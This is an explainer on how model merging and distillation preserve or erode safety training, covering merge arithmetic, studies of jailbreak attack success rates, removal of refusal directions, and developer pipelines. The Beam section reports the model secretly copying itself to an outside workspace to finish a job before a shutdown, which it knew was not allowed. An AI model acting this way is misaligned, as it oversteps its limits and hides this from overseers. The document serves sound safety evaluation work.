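$$\tau_{\text{refusal}} = (0.9,\,-0.6,\,0.5,\,0,\,0), \qquad \tau_{\text{skill}} = (0.1,\,0.2,\,-0.15,\,0.2,\,0.1).$$

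1. Trim: keep the three largest entries of each vector. The refusal vector stays as it is, and the skill vector becomes (0, 0.2, −0.15, 0.2, 0).
2. Elect signs: the entries add up to 0.9, −0.4, 0.35, 0.2 and 0, so the first four signs are plus, minus, plus and plus.
3. Average the entries that have the elected sign, which gives

$$\tau_{\text{merged}} = (0.9,\,-0.6,\,0.5,\,0.2,\,0).$$

The merge preserves refusal in full but keeps only one of the skill's five entries. The merged change points slightly away from the original skill vector, with an inner product of −0.065 between them.

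The refusal vector is about 3.4 times as long as the skill vector, and this difference decides the outcome. If the developer first multiplies the skill vector by 3.4, the merge becomes (0.9, 0.68, −0.51, 0.68, 0). Both disputed weights then come from the skill vector, and only the first entry comes from the refusal vector. TIES sets each disputed weight using only one side, so matching the lengths can change which side it uses but does not blend the two.

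### Refusal can overwrite harm grading

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, found this kind of imbalance between two forms of safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google chat model. One learned to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale, and the other to refuse disguised harmful requests. The researchers then merged the copies with equal weight. All figures in the table are percentages.

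| Model | Harm graded correctly | Attacks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading model | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal model | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Linear merge | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP merge | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES merge | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The merged models kept nearly all the refusals and almost none of the grading. (The linear and SLERP results are nearly identical, as expected for models with such similar weights.)

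It's less clear that the merged models lost the ability to recognise harm. Random guessing among four equally common grades would score 25%, so a model that scores 0.6% is mostly not giving grades. The original Gemma scored 0.3%, presumably for the same reason. The test therefore measures both whether a model replies with a grade and whether that grade is correct, and a merged model might still represent how harmful a prompt is while refusing to grade it.

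Choudhary and colleagues attribute the result to the size of the weight changes. In every layer, refusal training changed the weights four to five times as much as grading training did, measured by the length of the task vector. The two vectors were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so the changes did not oppose each other overall. But the changes to some individual weights had opposite signs, and the refusal model's sign prevailed in 73.5% of those conflicts.

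That explains the TIES results well, but plain averaging has no election for the larger vector to win. Let $g$ be the grading vector and $r$ the refusal vector, and take $r$ to be 4.5 times as long. The average keeps this share of the grading change:

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(g+r)\cdot g}{\|g\|^2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + 0.011 \times 4.5\right) \approx 0.52.$$

It keeps about half of the refusal change too, so averaging treats the two equally in this sense. The difference is in how far the merged model ends up from each source model. Its distance from the grading model is

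$$\left\|\tfrac{1}{2}(g+r) - g\right\| \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1 + 4.5^2}\;\|g\| \approx 2.3\,\|g\|,$$

which is more than twice as far as grading training had moved the original Gemma. Its distance from the refusal model is only about half the length of $r$. A large unrelated change could well disrupt a behaviour that depended on small ones.

The refusal model had also trained on far more data than the grading model, almost 262,000 examples compared with about 9,000. This difference does not fully explain the loss of grading skill. When the researchers retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples and repeated the merges, grading accuracy did not recover under three of the methods. It was 10.5% for both linear averaging and SLERP, and 0.4% for TIES. Under DARE-TIES, grading accuracy rose from 0.8% to 20.0%, but refusal of attacks fell from 85.3% to 29.2%.

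This only partly supports the size explanation. The retrained refusal model had far fewer large weight changes, and one method responded as expected. But equal amounts of data don't necessarily produce vectors of equal length, and the retrained model refused only 77.0% of attacks instead of 88.0%. Choudhary and colleagues suggest scaling the original vectors to the same length before merging them, which would separate the effect of vector length from the effect of weaker refusal.

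They also looked for the damage inside the models by switching off attention heads, which move information between tokens, to see which ones each task needed. The merged models still relied on 49% to 65% of the heads that grading had needed, yet none graded well. So a developer can't confirm that a skill survived by checking that the heads it needed are still in use.

The experiment covers one small model and one pair of tasks, and every merge weighted the two vectors equally. Giving the grading vector more weight might have preserved both behaviours.

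### When a merge destroys ordinary skills

Scaling task vectors to the same length doesn't guarantee a good merge either. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) did this before averaging the vectors in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, but their merge of the mathematics and coding versions of Qwen2.5-7B averaged only 49.5% on six ability tests. The base model that both versions came from averaged 68.0%, so the merge had lost abilities that existed before either version's specialist training.

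Lee and colleagues found that a merge is more likely to collapse when the task vectors are far apart in absolute terms. If two models change a weight by $a$ and $b$, the variance at that weight is $(a-b)^2/4$. In the TIES example, the first two weights both have a variance of 0.16, although the models disagree about direction only on the second. For $K$ models, the researchers average the variance over the weights to get $\bar I$ and compute a score,

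$$s = c\,\sqrt{\bar I / K},$$

where $c$ is the number by which the developer multiplies the averaged change. Computing it takes minutes and requires no test data.

Seven of their 22 merges collapsed. The score was above a fixed threshold for five of those seven and for none of the 15 harmless merges. The researchers predicted the outcomes of 14 merges before testing them and got 12 right. The other two had low scores but collapsed. One of these combined a coding model with its own instruction-tuned version, a combination most developers would probably have considered safe. Measures of sign conflict, the problem that TIES tries to solve, did worse than chance at predicting collapse.

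The paper's repair, PRISM, averages the task vectors and then shrinks the result, removing most entries. It brought the mathematics and coding merge back to 67.8%, but the change it applied was only 2.2% as long as the plain average, so the repaired model was very close to the base model. Shrinking every entry of the average to reach the same length worked equally well on these tests, at 68.1%, although PRISM was a few points better at coding. PRISM did not keep all of the skill, as the repaired model solved 30.2% of a set of harder mathematics problems, while the mathematics specialist solved 53.6%. Lee and colleagues did not test safety, and they warn that removing weight changes could also remove fragile safety training.

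Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, found a different predictor of skill loss, the distance between two models' activations on the same inputs. They used five methods to merge models fine-tuned for different language tasks, and the loss depended far more on the tasks than on the method. In 28 pairs made from Qwen2.5-3B, this distance predicted the loss for every method except DARE, while none of four measures of conflict between the weights significantly predicted it. In one group of eight tasks, replacing the least compatible task reduced the worst loss of performance from 70.8% to 17.8% with one substitute and 19.1% with another.

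Some merges lose the safety training or the skill for a simple geometric reason. If two models' activations on a prompt are a distance $\Delta$ apart, the merged model's activations must be at least $\Delta/2$ from those of one of them, whatever the merging method. A merge of a safe model and a specialist may be less constrained, because it has to resemble the safe model mainly on harmful prompts and the specialist mainly on the specialist's own tasks, so it does not need to match both on the same prompt. That might be part of why so many safety merges succeed.

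These results conflict less than they appear to. Both groups found that sign conflict was a poor predictor. The other weight measures Cao and colleagues tried were relative, so they would miss the absolute distances in Lee and colleagues' score. More elaborate merging rules have not solved the problem so far. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit et al., 2026) reports that methods designed to reduce interference typically brought no notable improvement over the base model.

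### One unsafe model can make the merge unsafe

A merged model can also inherit a lack of safety from one of its source models. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) gave the first clear evidence of this in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*. They merged Mistral-7B-Instruct with MAmmoTH2, a science and mathematics specialist, and separately merged Llama-3-8B-Instruct with OpenBioLLM, a biology specialist. Both specialists were much less safe than the chat models. The researchers gave each merged model 1,733 harmful prompts from BeaverTails and judged the answers with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta.

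They chose the merging weights in three ways: by trying many settings, by searching automatically using the specialists' questions and answers, and by running the same search with safety examples added. The table gives the share of safe answers and the accuracy on the specialist's subject, both in per cent.

| Model | Mistral pair: safe | Mistral pair: accuracy | Llama pair: safe | Llama pair: accuracy |
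|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 91.5 | 49.6 | 97.9 | 68.9 |
| Specialist alone | 64.8 | 53.1 | 48.3 | 71.8 |
| TIES, many settings tried | 72.7 | 53.7 | 89.3 | 74.1 |
| TIES, search on specialist data | 61.6 | 52.0 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| TIES, search with safety data added | 78.1 | 54.2 | 96.0 | 73.6 |
| SLERP, many settings tried | 75.1 | 53.7 | 82.3 | 74.1 |
| SLERP, search on specialist data | 71.9 | 52.9 | 86.0 | 74.2 |
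| SLERP, search with safety data added | 77.6 | 54.0 | 90.7 | 74.2 |

Without safety data, every merged model was less safe than its chat model. The TIES merge of the Mistral pair was even less safe than the specialist, MAmmoTH2, giving safe answers 61.6% of the time compared with 64.8%. Adding a third model, the mathematics model WizardMath, lowered the TIES merge's rate to 49.1%, well below all three of its source models, although WizardMath itself gave safe answers 80.0% of the time.

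OpenBioLLM was the least safe model in the study, but its merges with Llama were much closer in safety to Llama than to OpenBioLLM. The paper's subtitle, *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, is therefore a bit too strong for this pair. The researchers also chose each merge for accuracy, so safer settings may have been available.

Part of the loss could come from how they defined the task vectors. They used the chat model as the starting point and subtracted its weights from the specialist's. Write $p$ for the pretrained weights, $a$ for the change made by chat training and $d$ for the change made by specialist training. If the specialist came from the pretrained model and not the chat model, its task vector is $(p+d)-(p+a) = d-a$, and the merge is

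$$p + a + \lambda(d - a) = p + (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda d.$$

Adding more specialist training to the merge therefore removes more of the safety training. MergeAlign avoids this by keeping $a$ at full strength.

To prevent the loss, Hammoud and colleagues treated safety as one more skill for the merge to keep. An uncensored model wrote harmful questions, and the researchers collected the source models' refusals. They then searched for merging weights that gave a low value of

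$$L = L_{\text{safety}} + \alpha L_{\text{expert}},$$

where the first term measures how poorly the merged model predicts the refusals and the second how poorly it predicts the specialist's answers. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the Llama merge gave safe answers 96.0% of the time with TIES, only two points below Llama itself. Raising $\alpha$ to 1 lowered this to 88.9% without improving accuracy.

The remedy worked less well for the Mistral pair, whose best merge reached 78.3%, far below the chat model's 91.5%. The method also needs at least one source model that already refuses, because the refusals come from the source models. Llama Guard 2 both identified those refusals and judged the final answers, which could have favoured the method. The researchers did not test whether the merged models refused more harmless requests.

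Later work confirmed that an unsafe source model can do harm, but how much depends on the chat model and on how much of the unsafe model goes into the merge. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than LED-Merging, tested 120 merged models made from three chat models. Each merge added either a harmless mathematics fine-tune or an uncensored model to a chat model, using one of four methods and one of five merging strengths. The table shows the range of attack success rates (ASR, in per cent) on 400 harmful requests. An answer counted as harmful only if two classifiers both judged it harmful.

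| Chat model | Before merging | With mathematics model | With uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5 | 8.3–18.0 | 24.2–61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0 | 6.0–8.3 | 17.7–55.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 48.3 | 50.0–66.5 | 50.7–65.2 |

For Qwen and Llama, adding more of the uncensored model steadily raised ASR, while adding the mathematics model did not. ASR fell below the starting rate mainly because of how the classifiers judged requests for copyrighted text, so the drop is not a real safety gain. Mistral was already much less safe, and adding either model made it worse. The choice of merging method changed ASR by at most about 3.5 points.

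*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes models deliberately built to be safe individually but unsafe once merged, so testing every source model first does not guarantee a safe merge.

### Fixed tests can overstate a merged model's safety

Most evaluations of merged models send each harmful request once, in plain form. Ma, Shi and colleagues also tested their merges under attack, using 50 of the harmful requests. On the plain requests, both sets of mathematics merges looked fairly safe, with an ASR between 10% and 24% for Qwen2.5-7B and between 4% and 8% for Llama. One attack, which searched automatically for a prompt that worked against the particular model, raised the ASR of the Qwen merges to between 28% and 38%, but that of the Llama merges only to between 6% and 12%.

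A second attack, based on a fixed set of public jailbreak prompts, was often more successful. The next table shows ASR (%) for four chat models, each before and after merging with a mathematics model.

| Chat model | Plain requests, before | Plain requests, after | Second attack, before | Second attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5 | 10.0 | 76 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8 | 14 | 54 | 70 |
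| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 2 | 64 | 60 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 14 | 16 | 14 |

Gemma looked the safest on plain requests, but the attack succeeded 60% of the time after merging. For three of the mathematics merges in the table, the ASR was 56 to 60 points higher under attack than on plain requests. For Phi-4-mini, it was no higher under attack. The Llama mathematics merges were in between, at 22% to 24%.

These weaknesses mostly came from the chat models, not from merging. Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B were slightly more vulnerable before the merge than after it. Only Qwen2.5-14B became clearly more vulnerable, and its 16-point rise amounts to eight answers out of 50. The results don't support the researchers' suspicion that merging weakens the deeper part of a model's safety training while leaving its surface refusals intact. They do show that a merged model needs testing under attack, and that the same tests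 should be run on the original chat model for comparison.

Testing with one attack isn't enough either. The automatic search succeeded against the merged Gemma only 4% of the time, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the weakness the second attack exposed.

Ma and colleagues also tried to repair merges with uncensored models. They compared each chat model with a version from which someone had removed the refusal direction, and used the difference between the weights to estimate a set of safety directions. Let $P$ be the projection onto those directions. The share of a task vector that lies along them is

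$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\|P\tau\|^2}{\|\tau\|^2},$$

and the repair, SubSafe-Merge, removes that part before merging:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{chat}} + \lambda\,(\tau - P\tau).$$

The overlap was about 0.001 for mathematics and coding models and 0.99 for the uncensored model. The next table shows what the repair recovered at $\lambda = 0.6$. Each cell gives ASR (%) on plain requests, then under the automatic search.

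| Chat model | Before merging | Merged with uncensored model | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5 / 48 | 46.0 / 54 | 18.2 / 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0 / 22 | 30.7 / 34 | 18.0 / 16 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 48.3 / 50 | 59.0 / 68 | 48.0 / 66 |

On plain requests, all three models returned to about their original ASR. Qwen and Llama also improved under the automatic search, but Mistral hardly did. The repair did nothing against the second attack on Qwen, which succeeded 76% of the time both before merging and after the repair.

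The repair was also easier than it looks because the uncensored model and the one that defined the safety directions came from the same removal procedure. The projection therefore removed 99% of the task vector's squared length, leaving a vector only about 8% as long as the original. This made the repaired model almost identical to the original chat model, so it kept its score on school mathematics, as expected. This case doesn't test whether the method can separate a useful skill from a loss of safety when one task vector contains both.

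The repair did less for merges with other uncensored models. One had an overlap of 0.32, and the repair lowered the merge's ASR on plain requests from 62% to 42%, still twice the original rate. Another had lost its refusals through fine-tuning and had an overlap of 0.001, the same as a mathematics model. Its merge had an ASR of 47% before the repair and 45% after. Across six public uncensored models, overlap was a poor predictor of how dangerous each one was, so a low overlap is not evidence that a model is safe to merge. Asking the model some harmful questions is a better check.

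### Merged models can start repeating themselves

A merged model can keep its refusals and test scores and still write badly. In *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) studied merges meant to bring a model closer to human preferences. They tested sixteen models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES. Parts of the merged models' text degenerated, even when overall performance appeared to improve.

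Some of these merges interpolated between two models, and others extrapolated, pushing a model further in the direction that alignment training had taken it. Extrapolation can strengthen the alignment, but it produces weights that have not been tested in any training run. Subtraction carries a similar risk. Song and Zheng note that subtracting a bias vector too aggressively often makes a model less fluent.

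Repetition is a common form of the problem. *Beyond Parameter Arithmetic* (2026) found severe repetition in models merged with task arithmetic, TIES and DARE, although the source models hardly repeated themselves. The paper attributes this to changes across too many weights, which concentrate almost all of the output probability on a few tokens. Each repetition then makes the next one more likely. Even if the probability $q$ of repeating a phrase stayed fixed, the expected number of further repetitions would be $q/(1-q)$, which is 1 when $q$ is 0.5 and 19 when $q$ is 0.95. The paper's merging method, which changes fewer weights, kept repetition below 1.6%.

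Ability tests can miss this. Ma and colleagues' paper on LED-Merging shows merged models that solve a mathematics problem and then write the answer again and again. A test that checks only the answer gives these responses full marks. Safety tests can also miss the problem, because garbled replies can count as safe. Developers can catch both failures by reading some of the merged model's longer answers and comparing how often it and the original models repeat themselves.

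## When do developers distil, merge and train for safety?

The developers of several recent models trained for safety before combining skills into one model, and at least one did so again afterwards. Their technical reports usually describe the order of the steps but rarely give safety scores from before and after them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is an exception.

### A small model from a large one

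Developers still commonly use distillation for its oldest purpose, training a small model to imitate a larger one. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Hugging Face's overview of published training recipes, reports that Google distilled Gemma 3 from a larger instruction-tuned model after pretraining, and that Gemma 4 appears to follow a similar recipe. Alibaba used on-policy distillation from a large teacher to train the small models in its Qwen3 family, and found that this gave better results than reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the computing time.

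The overview covers cost and ability but not safety, so it doesn't show when the developers did safety training or whether they tested refusals before and after distillation. How much the student model learned about refusing depends heavily on whether they used any harmful prompts, since harmless ones teach it almost nothing about that.

### Several specialists into one student

Many developers now use distillation to combine skills. Models tend to forget what they learned in one round of reinforcement learning during the next, so developers train a separate specialist for each field and have one student learn from all of them. Hugging Face notes that the specialists are usually the same size as the student and come from the same base model. Hidden traits pass most easily between such models, so an unwanted trait in the coding specialist could in principle reach the student through harmless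 coding tasks.

Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, named this method multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists safety alignment among the fields in which Xiaomi trained teachers, with a judge model scoring their answers against written criteria. Distillation came last. Xiaomi could add an ordinary reward to the teacher's score for each token:

$$A_t = \log \frac{p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \alpha A_{\text{reward}}.$$

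A positive $A_t$ makes the token more likely. The second term lets a student outperform its teacher, but if the reward measures only task success, the term could also make the student behave less like a careful teacher.

Xiaomi compared the student with its best teacher on 12 tests of ability, none of which measured safety. On a mathematics exam, the student scored 94.1%, slightly above the teacher's 93.9%. On creative writing, where the best teacher was the student itself before distillation, its score fell from 90.1% to 86.2%. Its refusals could have weakened in the same way, but the results for the finished model don't include a safety test either. The writing score contradicts the report's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every field, and no reported test supports that claim for safety.

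Xiaomi has since changed the method. MiMo-V2.5's training also ended with distillation, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), but the teachers could include a frozen copy of the student. The copy is meant to limit drift on prompts where the other teachers would push the student towards unfamiliar outputs. This could protect refusals if the copy also scores answers to harmful prompts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) adds exercises that start partway through an existing conversation, and the student writes only the next turn. A developer could use such exercises to train a model to back out of a harmful conversation.

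*MOPD* (2026) replaced a mathematics teacher that shared the student's origin with a stronger model that did not. The student's overall score fell from 0.94 to 0.60, or from 0.91 to −1.19 with another version of the loss. If the same holds for safety teachers, a developer would do better to train one from the student's own base model than to use a safer model from elsewhere.

DeepSeek used the same two stages for DeepSeek-V4, training separate experts and then distilling them into one model. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports more than ten teachers. Neither summary of the pipeline identifies a safety teacher or gives safety scores for the distillation step.

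The Korean company Upstage did use a safety teacher. Its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling twelve specialists, including one for safety and one for abstention, into a single model as the last stage. Upstage left out the extra reward, partly so that the student couldn't exploit it. The company reports no safety benchmark results from before or after distillation. In a blind comparison on 835 turns of Korean conversation, judges preferred Solar Open 2 to DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 44.1% to 26.6%, and safety was among the areas where its lead was largest. This comparison with another company's model doesn't show how much of the safety teacher's behaviour the student kept.

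### Beam's safety before and after distillation

Reflection AI trained two teachers for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The agentic teacher specialised in reasoning and agent tasks, and the alignment teacher in helpfulness, safety and conversation. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the alignment teacher's fine-tuning data, and safety tasks made up 5% of its reinforcement learning. The student first trained on both teachers' data and on answers the teachers had written. In the on-policy distillation that followed, the alignment teacher scored every safety task, the agentic teacher scored every coding and mathematics task, and the two shared the scoring in fields such as instruction-following.

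Reflection AI tested safety with human-written conversations, about half of them adversarial. It reports relative changes at each step and absolute scores only at the end. If all these figures come from the same version of the test, the earlier scores must have been roughly as follows (in per cent).

| Model | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment teacher before reinforcement learning | about 86 | about 83 |
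| Alignment teacher after it | about 93 | about 74 |
| Distilled student | 88.9 | 81.5 |

Reinforcement learning made the teacher more cautious with both kinds of request. Distillation reversed more than half of the gain in refusals and most of the over-refusal, leaving the student close to where the teacher had been before reinforcement learning. Reflection AI saw the same pattern in earlier versions but doesn't identify a cause. The student may not have fully learned its teacher's behaviour, or learning from the agentic teacher may have made it less cautious. Distilling a second student from the alignment teacher alone would help distinguish these explanations.

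A student of two teachers might also behave like one or the other depending on how a prompt looks, which Reflection AI calls "split-braining". The company tested for this by putting hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts. The student's reasoning held up, but models sometimes ignored small changes, such as a request for a different format, until the prompt looked more like the alignment teacher's data. A harmful request that looks like a coding task is more worrying for safety. Reflection AI's safety suite includes tasks where a model with tools has to withhold an unsafe action, and developers who use separate teachers should pay particular attention to such tests.

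The company also ran 16 scenarios, 20 times each, in which the finished model could weaken a control over itself. Beam never resisted shutdown or undermined oversight in the scenarios that tested for this. But in another scenario, it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish a job, and began copying itself to an outside workspace so that the copy could finish the job. It did not disclose this, though its reasoning usually acknowledged beforehand that the copying was not allowed. Testing Beam only with a list of harmful requests would not have revealed this behaviour. Running the same scenarios on both teachers would indicate whether the behaviour came from one of them.

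### Experts merged by weights

Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a 111-billion-parameter model for business use, which the company made in five steps.

1. Cohere filtered sexual content and known sources of child abuse material out of the pretraining data.
2. It fine-tuned a general model to follow instructions.
3. From this model it made six experts, for code, safety, document retrieval, mathematics, languages and general long-context work, and merged them.
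4. It made six new experts from the merged model, using preference training or reinforcement learning, and merged those.
5. It "polished" the result with supervised fine-tuning, then alternated between preference training and RLHF.

Both merges included a safety expert model, and further training followed the second. Each merge was a weighted average, so with equal weights only a sixth of the safety expert's change would have entered the merged model. Cohere chose the weights by hand, and the merged model scored on average 1.8% below the experts, a much smaller drop than this dilution might suggest.

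A large loss in one area may barely change an average. Cohere tracked about 500 measures, and if all of them counted equally, nine could fall to zero while the average dropped by 1.8%. Losses that large are unlikely, because most scores stayed within 2.5% of the best expert's. But Cohere doesn't give separate safety scores from before and after the merge.

To keep expert models from degrading one another when merged, Cohere added a small amount of data from other fields to each expert's training. It also tried merges that left out one expert at a time to find which one was causing a problem. Some conflicts came only from small differences in style or formatting.

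Cohere reports that polishing had the biggest impact on the model's ability to respond safely and helpfully, but gives no safety score from before polishing, so we can't tell how much of the finished model's safety came from the safety experts and how much from polishing. The finished model gave safe answers to 70.4% of the company's test prompts, ranging from 61.2% on self-harm to 89.7% on violence and hate. It refused 1.1% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 7.1% of those in a harder internal set.

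### Early, late or both

Merging gives developers a simple reason to train for safety early. Suppose safety training changes a base model by $a$, and two kinds of task training then change it by $t_1$ and $t_2$. If the safety training comes first, averaging the two specialists gives

$$\theta_{\text{base}} + a + \tfrac{1}{2}(t_1 + t_2),$$

with the safety change at full strength. If only one specialist has had safety training, the average contains $\tfrac{1}{2}a$. Behaviour doesn't scale exactly with weights, as Command A shows, and task training can still erode $a$. But a developer who plans to branch and merge has good reason to train the shared starting point for safety.

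Shang and colleagues found that safety learned in pretraining can also last longer. But teaching safety at this stage may reduce a model's general ability, and pretraining is expensive to repeat if a company changes its policy. The data filters for Beam and Command A are much milder. They remove some unwanted material but don't teach a model to refuse.

Safety training done last can repair damage from a merge and reflect the developer's current policy. However, developers have to repeat it for every new model, and it can increase over-refusal, as it did in Beam's alignment teacher. A company that releases its weights also can't stop other people from undoing the safety training.

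Training for safety both early and late seems the best default, because early training can make the late training harder to undo. A short late round may be enough. Cohere found that a few steps of fine-tuning at a low learning rate brought many of a merged model's scores back to the experts' level, though it doesn't report this for safety. Testing is likely to be the larger burden, since Cohere found that merging took little compute and evaluation was a bottleneck. None of these companies has published a comparison of the same released model with and without its early or late safety training, so we don't know how much each stage adds at this scale.

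### Testing one pipeline

Suppose a company distils an aligned 70-billion-parameter chat model into an 8-billion-parameter student. It tunes the student to process insurance claims, then merges it with a coding model built from the same base model. The table shows where the company could add safety training and what to test.

| Step | Safety training | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | Choose a teacher that is careful but still helpful | Refusals, over-refusal and ambiguous tasks, for the teacher and the untrained student |
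| Distillation | Include harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous | The same tests on the student, with and without the chat template |
| Tuning for claims | Mix in some safety examples and save the earlier student | The same tests with the prompt planned for deployment, plus accuracy on claims |
| Merging | Check the coding model first, and avoid diluting the student's safety training | The same tests, plus jailbreaks, coding and longer answers that might repeat |
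| Final safety round | Train briefly on whatever the merged model now gets wrong | Everything above, then again after fine-tuning a copy |

The company should compare each model with the original student as well as with the previous version. Three steps that each raise the attack success rate by three points would all pass a five-point limit but together add nine points. The company would also need about 600 independent prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5% at the usual significance level.

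For ambiguous requests, it could copy the design of Reflection AI's suite, which sorts requests into four groups: clearly harmless, sensitive but acceptable, harmful behind an innocent pretext, and clearly harmful. The single-turn part has 15 prompts per group in each of 15 subjects, or 900 in total. The two middle groups are especially useful because a model can do well on the obvious cases just by recognising alarming words.

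The company should also test the claims agent on ambiguous tasks with no harmful request. A tester might ask it to tidy up duplicate claims when two records differ in one payment, and give it tools to delete, archive or flag them. Explicitly banning deletion would make this test too easy, since Dang and colleagues' agents mostly obeyed such bans. The company should run the test on the teacher, the student and the merged model to trace any unsafe behaviour to the step where it appeared.

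If tuning for claims weakens refusals, the saved student can serve as a teacher to restore them. Hugging Face describes a similar repair in GLM-5, whose developers used an earlier version of the model as the teacher in a final round of distillation to recover abilities that had weakened during reinforcement learning. If the merge weakens refusals, repeating it without the coding model, or with less weight on it, would show whether that model is responsible.

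The last test is to fine-tune one copy of the finished model on ordinary claims data and another on the same data with a small share of harmful examples, then repeat the safety tests on both. If a single pass through the ordinary data removes the refusals, customers who adapt the model will probably remove them by accident. A longer final round of training might not fix that, and the company may need to start from a more robust student model.
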